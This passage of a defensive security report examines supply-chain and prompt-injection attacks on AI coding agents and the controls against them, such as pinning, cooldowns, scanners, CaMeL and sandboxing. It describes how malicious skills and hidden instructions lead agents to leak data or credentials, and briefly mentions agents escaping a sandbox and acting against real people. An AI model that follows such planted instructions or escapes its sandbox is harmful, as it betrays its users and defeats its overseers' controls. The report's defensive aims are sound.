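Pinning doesn't protect against choosing a malicious package in the first place, such as the one in PromptMink. It also can't control content hosted elsewhere. Red Hat's *Securing Claude Code plug-ins* (2026) points out that a plug-in can pin the address of an MCP server but not the server's replies, which the operator can change without a commit, a review or an automated test.

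### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents already pin plug-ins, which are bundles of skills, tools and settings. A marketplace lists each plug-in's repository and the hash of the reviewed commit. The security company AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all failed to check that they had received that commit, a flaw it named Plugin4Shell (Help Net Security, *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched*, 2026).

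To install a plug-in, the agent's harness downloads the repository and tells Git to switch to the pinned hash. But Git accepts branch names in the same place as hashes, and a branch is a label that can be moved to a different commit. IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI* explains that an attacker who controls the repository can create a branch whose name is the pinned hash. If that is also the default branch, Git may switch to the branch instead of the commit. The agent then loads the attacker's version while its settings still show the approved hash. Gemini CLI fetched commits by a different method, with the same result. In all four agents, comparing the active commit with the pinned one after the switch would have exposed the swap.

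The victim didn't have to do anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plug-ins in the background by default. They repeated the faulty step whenever a marketplace approved a new version and changed the pin. An attacker could submit a harmless update, wait for approval and then create the misleading branch.

The attack requires a host that allows such branch names, as Bitbucket and self-hosted Git servers do. GitHub forbids them and cited this in its response about Copilot, but AIR replied that Copilot also accepts repositories hosted elsewhere. Exposure therefore depends on how many plug-ins come from hosts other than GitHub.

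AIR notified the four vendors in June 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI fixed their agents. By mid-September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot. Google had decided to retire Gemini CLI without fixing it and advised users to move to a newer agent, which has no such pinning system.

AIR calls Plugin4Shell "the first supply chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem", but that is doubtful, since Nesbitt had already listed several package-management flaws in agent platforms. AIR also sells a marketplace and a filter that it says were unaffected. No language model makes a decision during the attack, and a package manager with the same bug would have been equally exposed. In this case, therefore, an old control carries over to agents, but the makers of the affected products left out its most important step.

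AIR also says it found 925 skills in active use that someone had taken over from their original maintainers, and that these skills reached 134,000 agents. If so, an attacker would have had many trusted repositories to choose from. AIR's demonstrations showed that the attack worked, but not that anyone had used it against real users.

### Cooldowns

A cooldown makes a package manager ignore any version younger than a set age. Suppose the cooldown lasts *c* days and a malicious version stays available for *w* days. Someone who always waits can install it only during the last

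*w* − *c*

days, and never if *w* is smaller than *c*. A cooldown of one day would have kept out the malicious versions of Axios, Cline and agent-framework, since even Cline's, which lasted longest, was available for only about eight hours.

The security engineer William Woodruff argued for cooldowns in a November 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. Nesbitt (2026), in *Package Managers Need to Cool Down*, reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had windows of under a week. The sample is small and probably leans towards short windows, because undiscovered attacks have no measured window. But the npm and PyPI cases in this report fit the pattern.

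By March 2026, several package managers had a setting for this. pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm's own program, both added one in September 2025 (Willison, 2026). Both let users exempt packages they trust.

Exemptions matter because a waiting period also delays security fixes. If attackers are already exploiting a flaw, a seven-day wait gives them seven more days. A programmer can exempt the package, but a permanent exemption also lets in any later malicious release. It is safer to exempt only the version that contains the fix, after someone has checked it. Datadog's *Dependency cooldowns* adds that waiting doesn't protect against ordinary programming mistakes, which may go unnoticed for years. Datadog sells tools that look for such mistakes.

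Nesbitt describes a proposal for a standard cooldown setting in every tool, partly to give people time to respond to automated attacks. But an agent that can edit a project's settings can also turn the cooldown off. An attacker could use documentation to present a malicious release as an urgent security fix and tell the agent to skip the wait. A company can avoid this by applying the cooldown on its internal package mirror, where the agent has no permission to change it.

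### If everybody waits

Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, accepts that people detect most supply-chain attacks within days, but objects that someone else has to install the package first. If everybody waited a week, the first victims would install the malicious version a week later. In *On dependency cooldowns*, insanitybit (2025) grants only that cooldowns are easy and doubts that they are a real solution.

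Security companies would still catch many attacks if every programmer adopted a cooldown, because they scan new releases without waiting. StepSecurity, for example, flagged Cline's bad release within minutes.

They would miss some attacks that only show up in normal use. The engineer who discovered the XZ Utils backdoor, for example, was running an early version and noticed logins had become slightly slower. Attackers could also make malware wait longer before doing anything suspicious, and the npm malware that planted a rogue MCP server already delayed part of its search.

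A cooldown is less useful in skill stores because fewer people are watching them. The Paperclip skills stayed up for 22 days after they turned malicious, so a seven-day cooldown would still have left 15 days to install them. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* reports that Vercel and GitHub took the skills down within 12 hours of hearing about them from Zenity, so most of the delay came before Zenity's report.

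### Trusted publishing

GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes trusted publishing, in which a maintainer tells npm which repository and workflow file may release a package. A workflow file contains the instructions for an automated job. When the job runs, GitHub issues it a short-lived, signed credential that names the repository and the workflow. npm accepts the release if these match the maintainer's settings.

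Trusted publishing lets maintainers release packages without a long-lived token that a thief could steal. This might have protected LiteLLM, whose token leaked through the compromised scanner Trivy, provided that the scanner and the release ran as separate jobs. But maintainers also have to disable their old tokens, which Cline failed to do. Some maintainers had a reason to keep one, because npm used to allow only one trusted-publishing configuration per package, which didn't always cover test versions. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced in September that a package can now have several.

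Another weakness became public in October. *How AI coding tools could amplify software supply-chain attacks* (Adebayo, 2026) reports research by Bloom Security, which found that npm recognised a trusted repository by its name instead of its permanent ID number. If a project moves to a new account and somebody else registers the old name, that person may look like the authorised publisher without having stolen anything.

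Bloom found more than 1,500 vulnerable packages, and GitHub released a fix on 2 October, almost four months after Bloom's report. Most of the packages must have had few users, since together they had about 10 million downloads, a tenth of what Axios gets in a week.

The flaw had nothing to do with agents, although Adebayo's article presents it as a warning about them. The article says that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical company computer and up to 350 on a programmer's. These are Bloom's own figures, and the article appeared in a section for outside contributors. Bloom also says it stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the vulnerable packages. A vulnerable package isn't necessarily malicious, so this doesn't show that the agent was about to install malware.

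### Valid signatures on malicious packages

npm automatically generates a provenance attestation, the signed record of a package's build, when a public package comes from a public repository through trusted publishing. The attestation helps when a thief publishes from somewhere else. A program that insisted on one would have refused Cline's malicious release, which had none.

Malware can also carry an accurate attestation. On 1 June 2026, more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages contained a worm that stole credentials. Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, explains that the attacker had taken over a maintainer's account and used it to create temporary branches containing a fake release workflow. npm checked the name of the workflow file but not the branch, so it accepted the releases. The attestations accurately recorded the temporary branches, but nobody checked that information.

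Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* describes the same trick. Anyone who can add a branch can put a file with the expected name on it. GitHub's credential includes the branch the job ran on, but npm's default settings don't require a particular branch. A project can prevent this by also requiring a named GitHub environment that only its main branch can use.

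The attack on TanStack in May reached further into the release process, because the project's real release job produced the credential. *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), from the software build-security project SLSA, describes the steps. The attacker proposed a change to TanStack's code, and a badly configured job ran the attacker's code with the project's own privileges. That code planted malicious files in a cache. The release job later loaded those files, which read the job's credential from the computer's memory and used it to publish directly to npm.

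A signature doesn't show whether it was made by the release job's own steps or by malicious code running inside the job. The build system grants its identity to the whole job, so any code in it can use that identity. The suspected route into Cline also went through a shared cache, which suggests that maintainers should give release jobs a separate cache or none.

OpenJS Foundation's *Publishing securely on npm* recommends that small teams with critical packages publish from a maintainer's own computer, using strong two-factor login. The Axios attacker got in through a maintainer's computer, so this moves the risk there rather than removing it. Asking for approval from a second location should help more. npm now lets a release wait for a maintainer's approval, and since September 2026 nobody can approve a waiting release until a malware scan has finished.

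*Adventures in Nodeland*, a newsletter about JavaScript, argues that trusted publishing shows who published a package but not whether they meant to. For an agent's add-ons, even proof of intent would not be enough, because a stranger can deliberately publish a malicious skill from their own repository with a valid attestation. The attestation would help a company accept skills only from publishers it knows, but it can't show that the instructions are safe to follow.

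### Inventories of components

An inventory of components, often called a software bill of materials, lists the outside code in a program and the version of each piece. It helps a company quickly find a component in its software after someone has discovered that the component is bad, but it doesn't block attacks.

The Axios malware tried to replace the package.json of plain-crypto-js, the malicious dependency, with a clean one that gave a different version number. An inventory made from the installed files a day later could have listed the wrong version of that package. A company would have done better to keep a list of what its build servers downloaded.

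A useful inventory for an agent would also include each skill, instruction file and MCP server. The main inventory formats can describe AI models, but the tools that fill them in mostly read package lists and lock files, which don't include a skill that somebody copied into a folder. This makes cleanup harder after an attack. The Next Web notes that copies of the Paperclip instructions could remain in other repositories and on users' machines, where their owners have to delete them by hand. Recording a hash of every skill file would help to find exact copies, but it would miss a copy with even one word changed.

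Prompts and MCP servers are harder to list. A company can record the standing instructions it gives an agent and a server's current tool descriptions, but it can't list in advance any future descriptions or the documents the agent will read.

Even with a complete inventory, a company depends on someone announcing that a component is dangerous. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn OpenCode Quietly Patched Critical RCE Flaw* (2026) reports that the security company Pillar Security found a flaw in OpenCode, a popular open-source coding agent. A malicious MCP server could run code on a user's Windows machine while the agent was logging in to the server. OpenCode's makers replied that malicious MCP servers were outside their threat model. They fixed the flaw on 28 September but published no advisory and no CVE, the public identifier that security tools use to look up flaws. A company could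 have known which version of OpenCode it had and still received no warning. According to the researchers, the crucial part of the fix was an update to an ordinary dependency.

### Testing scanners on skills

A scanner looks for known malware or for suspicious patterns, such as code that reads password files and then contacts a server. Several companies now sell or give away scanners for skills, so Red Hat overstates the gap when it calls the text of a skill the one part of a plug-in with "no automated defense". *MalSkillBench* tested nine of these scanners, along with older tools designed for packages.

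The researchers assembled 3,944 malicious skills. They collected 703 that attackers had published on ClawHub, took 27 from scanners' own test files, and had a language model with its refusals disabled write the other 3,214. Of the generated skills, 1,346 attacked through code and 1,300 through written instructions. The remaining 568 were mixed attacks, in which the agent followed written instructions to prepare a file that a script then used. The researchers ran each generated skill in an isolated environment and kept it only if the expected behaviour appeared. For harmless examples, they used 4,000 of ClawHub's most downloaded skills.

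The package scanners did badly at telling malicious skills from harmless ones. Datadog's GuardDog caught 15.4% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.2% of the harmless ones. Microsoft's OSSGadget caught 97.3% of the malicious skills but also flagged 89.7% of the harmless ones.

GuardDog couldn't analyze English instructions, and it also missed most of the attacks that used code. Even if all 609 skills it caught had contained malicious code, it would have missed about three-quarters of those attacks. One likely reason is that most of the real skills contained no malware. Their instructions were for the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite from somewhere else.

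Prompt-injection filters were no better. One flagged every skill, whether malicious or harmless. Llama Guard 3, Meta's filter, raised six false alarms but caught only 12.9% of the attacks. Combining a package scanner with a prompt-injection filter could raise the detection rate to 100%, but the combination also flagged most harmless skills.

Scanners designed for skills did better, especially those that used a language model to read the text and code together.

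| Scanner | Malicious code caught | Malicious instructions caught | Mixed attacks caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, fixed rules only | 46.9% | 18.7% | 72.0% | 9.6% |
| Cisco, with a language model | 96.5% | 83.1% | 98.9% | 36.6% |
| AI-Infra-Guard (Tencent) | 99.2% | 74.8% | 99.1% | 15.5% |
| Sentry, with a language model | 99.8% | 97.6% | 99.8% | 23.4% |

All four scanners caught fewer malicious instructions than malicious code. Sentry's, the strongest, still caught 97.6% of prompt injections, and its main weakness was false alarms. These results don't support the claim in the paper's summary that Sentry's scanner "collapses" on prompt injection.

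False alarms matter more in a store, where few skills are malicious, than in a test where half are. Suppose a store has 10,000 skills and 16 are malicious, roughly the confirmed rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found in January. Sentry's scanner would probably catch all 16, but it would also flag about 2,300 harmless skills. A reviewer would have to check nearly 150 harmless skills for every malicious one.

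### Real attacks and invented ones

The ranking changes when only the 703 real skills are counted. VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus programs, caught 21.6% of the whole collection but 87.9% of the real attacks, and it flagged only four harmless skills. Most real attackers used skills to deliver ordinary malware, which antivirus programs are good at recognising. Antivirus scanning, one of the oldest methods, may therefore be among the most practical for now.

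That could change quickly because two accounts had published 81% of the real skills. A new attacker who wrote instructions instead of delivering malware would be much harder for VirusTotal to catch.

The generated attacks give a better idea of what might come next, but they also have limitations. The researchers counted a written instruction as working if it changed the agent's behaviour or if the agent recognised and refused it, so some of the text attacks would have failed anyway. All the generated skills also came from one language model, so they may share a style that makes them easier to detect than a human attacker's work.

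### Reducing false alarms with SkillGate

*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool designed to make false alarms rare enough for everyday use. Before the agent can load a skill, the tool searches the skill's text for 530 suspicious patterns. If it finds none, it lets the skill through. Otherwise it sends the passages around the matches to a language model, which decides whether they are malicious.

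In a test on 1,500 real harmless skills and 150 malicious ones that people wrote for the test, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious skills and flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones, an average of 17 per run. SkillGate's patterns alone caught 90% of the malicious skills but flagged 27.1% of the harmless ones, so adding the language model removed nearly all the false alarms but missed about 20 more attacks. ClawVet, a scanner with fixed rules, caught 89.3% of the malicious skills and flagged half of the harmless ones.

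In the hypothetical store with 16 malicious skills, SkillGate would flag about 12 of them, along with about 113 harmless ones. A person could check the flagged skills in a few days.

Cisco's scanner performed very differently in the two studies. With a language model, it caught 92.7% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench and flagged 36.6% of the harmless ones. In Yang and colleagues' test, with the same underlying language model, it caught 18.0% and flagged 0.73%. That test used different malicious skills and counted only the scanner's most serious warnings. A vendor's detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate and a description of the attacks.

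SkillGate's results don't separate malicious scripts from malicious instructions, but its design suggests that instructions would be harder to detect. A skill that matches no pattern never reaches the language model. The email skill that told an agent to add a hidden recipient used ordinary words about email, so it could easily have matched no pattern. The researchers also assumed an attacker who didn't know about SkillGate. Its rules are public, so an attacker could keep rewriting a skill until it passed.

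### The controls compared

The table combines the test results with what the recorded attacks suggest about each control.

| Control | Against malicious code | Against malicious text |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning to a hash | Keeps out later changes, if the installer checks the hash | Works equally well for text in a pinned file; no help with emails, web pages or a server's replies |
| Cooldown | Blocks versions that someone else detects before the wait ends | Probably weaker, because detection may take longer; no help with text that has no release date |
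| Trusted publishing and provenance | Defeats a thief who has only an old token, once tokens are disabled; fails if the thief controls the build | Can show which repository the text came from, but not whether an agent should follow it |
| Inventory | Helps to find affected machines after a discovery | Helps only if it includes skills, instruction files and MCP servers |
| Scanner with fixed rules | Cisco's caught 46.9% | Cisco's caught 18.7% |
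| Scanner with a language model | Three caught 96.5% to 99.8%, with many false alarms | The same three caught 74.8% to 97.6%, with the same false alarms |

### An experiment on matched attacks

Researchers have tested scanners on attacks that use scripts and attacks that use plain-English instructions, but the two sets had different goals, so the comparison isn't quite fair. A better experiment would use pairs of attacks with the same goal. For example, two copies of a report-writing skill could both be designed to send a file of fake credentials to a test server. One would use a script, and the other would contain plain-English instructions for the agent to send the file with its normal tools. Researchers could use a third, harmless copy to measure false alarms.

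The researchers would put these skills in a private store, some as new entries and some as updates to skills that the agents already had. They would give several agents ordinary tasks, at first with no controls and then with one control at a time. If *a* attacks succeed without a control and *b* succeed with it, the control blocks

1 − *b*/*a*

of them. Suppose 80 of 100 code attacks succeed without a scanner and 8 succeed with one, while the numbers for text attacks are 40 and 20. The scanner then blocks 90% of the successful code attacks but only 50% of the text attacks. Using a separate starting point for each kind matters, because agents already refuse some written instructions and the scanner shouldn't get credit for that.

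Testing cooldowns would require outsiders to look for the attacks. Security companies could monitor the store without knowing which skills were malicious, while the researchers recorded how long each one took to find. If the companies found the malicious scripts within hours but the malicious instructions only after weeks, a seven-day wait would protect users from the scripts but not the instructions.

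A second round should let attackers adapt by giving a team the same scanners and a fixed number of hours to rewrite each attack without changing its goal. If updating the rules made the scripts easy to catch again, but reworded instructions kept getting through, companies would need to rely less on inspecting text and more on restricting what an agent can do after reading it.

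## Limiting what a misled agent can do

A company can restrict an agent's actions without having to recognise the text that might mislead the agent. David C recommends putting more effort into such restrictions than into keeping malicious text away from the model. He favours "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards", which are ordinary code that applies the same rule every time. A mail server set to block an agent's messages to outside addresses will block them however an attacker words the request, whereas a filter for malicious text has to recognise each new wording. Filters and training have not held up against attackers who adapt. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that such attackers beat most of twelve published defences more than 90% of the time.

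David C suggests that designers assume an attacker can operate every tool the agent has, then ask what the worst result would be. If they can't accept the risk that remains after adding safeguards, they probably shouldn't use a language model for the job. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies likewise advise organisations to consider lower-risk ways of handling repetitive tasks, including dropping tasks that have little value.

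### The privilege rule

David C takes his simplest rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. As a formula,

permitted actions = *U* ∩ *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ

where *U* is the set of things the user may do, and each *A* is the set of things one author may do. The authors are everyone whose text is in the model's context, which is all the text the model has in front of it. The symbol ∩ keeps only the actions that appear in every set.

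Suppose an agent sorts public bug reports for a maintainer and can reach the project's publishing token. It opens a report from a stranger.

| Action | Maintainer | Stranger | Agent, after reading the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read public reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Post a comment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Add a label to a report | Yes | No | No |
| Run commands on the build server | Yes | No | No |
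| Publish a release with the token | Yes | No | No |

The agent must not be able to publish, so it should have no access to the publishing token. It must not have command-line access either, because it could use that to reach the token indirectly. Cline's triage job, for example, never held the publishing tokens, but it could run commands and shared a cache with a job that held them.

The rule also forbids adding labels, which is the agent's whole job. The maintainer could make an exception, since a wrong label does little harm and is easy to correct, but should understand that the exception lets any stranger influence the labels.

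The rule suits an agent that answers one customer at a time, because the agent can look up that customer's orders and nobody else's. It works badly when several people's text is in the same context. If two customers may not see each other's orders, an agent that has read emails from both can't look up either customer's orders. The author of a random web page usually has no permissions inside the company, so after reading the page the agent could do almost nothing.

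Limiting what a misled agent can do also requires tracking who wrote each piece of text. If a maintainer pastes a stranger's error message into a request, the system will probably treat the stranger's words as the maintainer's. Narisetty and colleagues found that all the systems they compared left this problem underspecified.

### Six ways to design an agent

Most practical designs are less strict than the privilege rule. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that follow, to different degrees, the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

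| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | A hostile user can get it to pick the wrong action from the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its sequence of tool calls before it reads outside data | Change what a planned email says |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get the wrong answer for the attacker's own document |
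| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads outside text but has no tools | Falsify a value, such as an email address |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a complete program before it reads outside data | Change the data that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system deletes the user's request once it has turned it into, say, a database query | A hostile user can affect the query, but not the final answer directly |

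The map-reduce design would solve the labelling problem. For each bug report, a model with no tools would return one of five permitted labels, and ordinary code would add it to the report. At worst, a hostile report would receive the wrong label. However, the agent could no longer investigate the bug, and Cline's maintainers presumably let theirs run commands so that it could.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications and describe the trade-offs without measuring them. In each case, making the agent less general makes it safer. They think general-purpose agents built on current models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for particular jobs.

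### How CaMeL works

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced CaMeL, the best-known system of this kind, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It extends the dual-LLM design that Willison proposed in 2023. Willison's *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) explains CaMeL using a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

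1. A *privileged* model sees the request but not the email. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches tags that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns an address. The address inherits the email's tags.
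4. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks a policy. If the address is one the user trusts, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

An instruction hidden in the email can't add a step, because the program is written before the quarantined model reads the email. It could still make that model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The original dual-LLM design had this weakness, and the policy check in step 4 is meant to fix it. CaMeL calls its tags capabilities. The interpreter uses them to decide whether to refuse an action, whereas Hardy's capabilities grant access by themselves.

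CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 simulated tasks in areas such as banking and office work. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks it was meant to stop succeeded. It used nearly three times as many tokens, so each task cost more to run.

### A higher price in a later test

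*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with two newer models.

| | Tasks completed, GPT-5.2 | Tasks completed, MiMo-v2.5 | Successful attacks, both models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7% | 70.8% | 5 of 622 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5% | 37.5% | 0 of 588 |

With the policies off, CaMeL still wrote its program before reading any outside text, and this alone stopped almost every attack. Turning the policies on stopped the rest but cut the number of completed tasks by almost half. The exact size of that drop is uncertain because the test set is small, some of the attack runs didn't finish, and the paper reporting the results presents a rival to CaMeL. The drop is also hard to compare with results from the original test, which used a different model and more kinds of task.

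The policies are still worth having. In two-thirds of the pairings of task and attack, the attacker needed a tool that the task shouldn't require, such as a payment tool when the user had asked for a summary of recent transactions. A real attacker would concentrate on the other third. Even the first two-thirds weren't completely safe with the policies off. In two runs, the user had told the agent to do exactly what a file said, and CaMeL's privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every tool. This let the attacker choose a tool through text in the file.

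The rival system, Randori, lets the planning model declare in advance which untrusted data the program may act on. With GPT-5.2 it completed 75% of the tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both were on a task in which the user asked the agent to pay a bill described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the bill. Because the user had asked for the payment, tracking where the data came from couldn't reveal the fraud. The only way to block it was to stop the agent from paying any bill it read in a file.

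### What else researchers have built and measured

CaMeL's guarantee covers one agent at a time. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a coordinating agent asked a database agent for details of job applicants, then told a messaging agent to send a colleague a summary. Each agent ran CaMeL with no extra policies, and none broke its own rules. An instruction hidden in the database passed through the database agent and the coordinator as untrusted data. But the coordinator put the summary inside its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so it followed the hidden instruction and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

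Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The improvement from 0.2% to zero is tiny, so the constructed attack is better evidence of the weakness than the benchmark. Agents also completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the reduction was smaller with stronger models.

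*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the whole plan before any tool runs. The software converts the program into a map of all the steps it could take and tests the map against rules about their order. One rule is that nobody may disconnect a computer from the network until the incident-response team approves. If a path breaks a rule, the software shows that path to the planning model, which can try again. A project could use the same method to require a maintainer's approval on every path that ends in publishing a package. The map is simplified, so the check may reject some safe plans.

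*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the idea to agents that operate a computer by looking at its screen. The planning model writes a single program up front, with branches for what the screen might show.

It is less clear whether fixed rules withstand a determined attacker. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permitted ones but lets a language model update the list during a task. They wrote an attack meant to persuade that model to permit the harmful call. Ordinary attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The special attack did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. The researchers tested only one hand-written attack on a small, weak model, and they admit that the attack may have been poor. They also work for a company building tools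 on this approach.

The results so far may also overstate how well these systems work. *AgentDyn* (2026) found that nearly all the defences with near-perfect scores on older benchmarks "struggle substantially" on more open-ended tasks. In some of its tasks, the agent comes across *helpful* instructions as it works. A program written before the agent has read anything can't easily include a step that only appears in the documentation, and coding agents often encounter such steps.

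### Sandboxes and outgoing connections

CaMeL and similar designs need software built around them. Other limits can be applied to almost any agent, and they make up most of the NCSC's interim advice. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the advice, dated 20 August 2026, followed several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. The NCSC is still working on formal guidance to replace it.

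The NCSC says agents should always run in a sandbox, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. For the riskiest work, it prefers an environment with no outside connection, where staff have already downloaded the necessary tools and information. It warns that an agent may find and exploit a flaw in the sandbox, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks. OpenAI's agents found and exploited such a flaw when they escaped through their package server, and the misconfigured tests at Anthropic show why someone has to check that a supposedly closed connection is closed.

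If an agent needs network access, the NCSC advises blocking all connections by default and allowing only those on a list. This would have helped against the Axios malware, because its install script had to download a backdoor from the attacker's server, which no reasonable list would have included.

A list of permitted sites is less useful when the attacker uses a site that the agent also needs. The malware in the 2025 Nx attack uploaded stolen credentials to public repositories on GitHub, which most coding agents have to reach. The NCSC proposes a proxy, a program between the agent and the network that can distinguish between different kinds of requests to the same service. Such a proxy could let an agent download code from GitHub but hold any request to create a public repository until a person approves it.

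### Credentials that expire or stay hidden

The NCSC wants each agent to have its own identity, separate from its user's, and only the credentials its task requires. These credentials should expire as soon as practical. Cursor's attacker found credentials in stored agent sessions, but a token that lasts ten minutes is useless to a thief who finds it in an old log.

Short-lived credentials don't protect against malware that is already running while they are valid. In the TanStack attack, malicious code read a short-lived credential from the release job's memory and immediately used it to publish. The NCSC therefore also suggests having a proxy add the credential to requests after they leave the agent, so that neither the agent nor any malware running beside it ever holds the credential.

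A misled agent can still make any request that the proxy accepts. If the proxy adds a publishing token to every upload, an attacker who controls the agent can publish a package without seeing the token. Hiding a credential prevents its theft, but someone still has to decide which requests the proxy may add it to.

### Approval and shutdown

The NCSC distinguishes between systems where people approve each action beforehand, systems where people watch and can step in, and systems that run without human review. It recommends keeping people involved in higher-risk uses, with a named person or group responsible for what the agent does.

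Anthropic's study of developers showed that approval protects least when agents ask for it constantly. CaMeL's developers acknowledge the same problem, since the system has to ask the user when a policy doesn't settle whether to allow an action. Willison points out that experts also make mistakes when tired, citing the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged.

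Asking a person for approval should work better for a few rare decisions, such as publishing a release, especially if the request includes useful information. "Send this email?" gives a tired user little reason to pause. CaMeL's tags would let the system add that the recipient's address came from a stranger's message and that the user has never written to it before. None of the tests described here measured how much this would improve people's decisions.

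The NCSC also says an organisation must always be able to "pull the plug". Stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so the organisation should also be able to cut the agent's network access and its connection to the model. Cutting the model connection matters because the model often runs on another company's servers, and a forgotten copy of the agent can do nothing without the model.

A shutdown limits damage only after somebody notices a problem. AISI discovered its July incident on the 28th and contained it quickly, but the agents had been acting against real people since the 25th, according to the passage of AISI's report that Willison quotes. The NCSC suggests starting with experiments during office hours, when staff can watch, and moving to nights and weekends only once the controls have proved effective. It also encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy for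 outsiders to identify. That would have helped the RubyGems team, who had to deal with thousands of packages without knowing whose agents had made them.

### Principles from 1975

Much of this advice matches the eight principles for designing secure systems in Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Narisetty and colleagues apply several of them to agents. Taking the publishing token away from the triage agent follows the principle of least privilege. Blocking all connections except those on a list is a fail-safe default. CaMeL's check before every tool call applies complete mediation, the principle that a system should check every access.

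Two more of the 1975 principles fit the recorded failures. Saltzer and Schroeder advised minimizing the mechanisms that users share, but Cline's triage and release jobs shared a cache. They also wanted protection to be easy enough to use that people would routinely apply it correctly, and a stream of approval requests does not meet that standard.

Applying the principles to a language model takes new engineering. An operating system records which user owns a file, but a model's summary of five emails has no obvious owner. CaMeL cautiously gives the quarantined model's output the tags of everything the model read. This is safe, but it is one reason the policies block so many legitimate tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues then had to design a way to preserve the tags when one agent communicates with another.

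Least privilege is also harder to apply when nobody knows the task in advance. An administrator can work out once which files a payroll program needs, but a general-purpose agent gets a new task every few minutes, and each may need different access. Somebody has to write and maintain policies that cover all these tasks, and CaMeL's developers list this work among the system's main drawbacks. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles to get such policies right. Progent uses a model to write the rules, which saves this work but makes the defence depend again on a model that can be misled.

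### An agent that has to install packages

Coding agents are the hardest case because their tasks include fetching and running strangers' code. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider three designs for a coding agent.

One way to limit a misled agent is to have it ask the user before it downloads a package. This burdens the user, and the agent could get around it by adding the malicious package to the code and leaving the user to install it when the program fails to run. Another is to run the agent in a sandbox and let it use only trusted sources of code and documentation. The researchers accept that these restrictions make the agent much less useful.

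They consider the third design the safest. A quarantined model reads the package's documentation and passes on only a strictly formatted list of its functions, for example with names of no more than 30 characters. A hidden instruction is unlikely to get through. But the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on, and the design does nothing about the package's code, so an install script would run as before.

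CaMeL's tags could help with part of this problem. A policy could allow an install only if the package's name came from the user or the project's own files, and refuse a name that came from a bug report or a web page. This would stop the attack Khan tested on Cline and the one Willison imagined, in which a package's documentation tells the agent to fetch another, malicious package.

A policy that checks who chose a package and where it came from would not have stopped the malicious version of Axios. On the night of 31 March, a project's own files named Axios, the registry was the real one, and the maintainer's account had published the release. To block the install, the policy would have had to take into account what the new version did when it ran, which permission rules don't cover.

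Since the policy can't establish whether the package is safe, the company has to limit what the package can do. The agent could install it in a disposable sandbox that holds no credentials and can connect only to the company's internal package mirror. The Axios install script would still have run there, but it couldn't have reached the attacker's server and would have had no credentials to steal.

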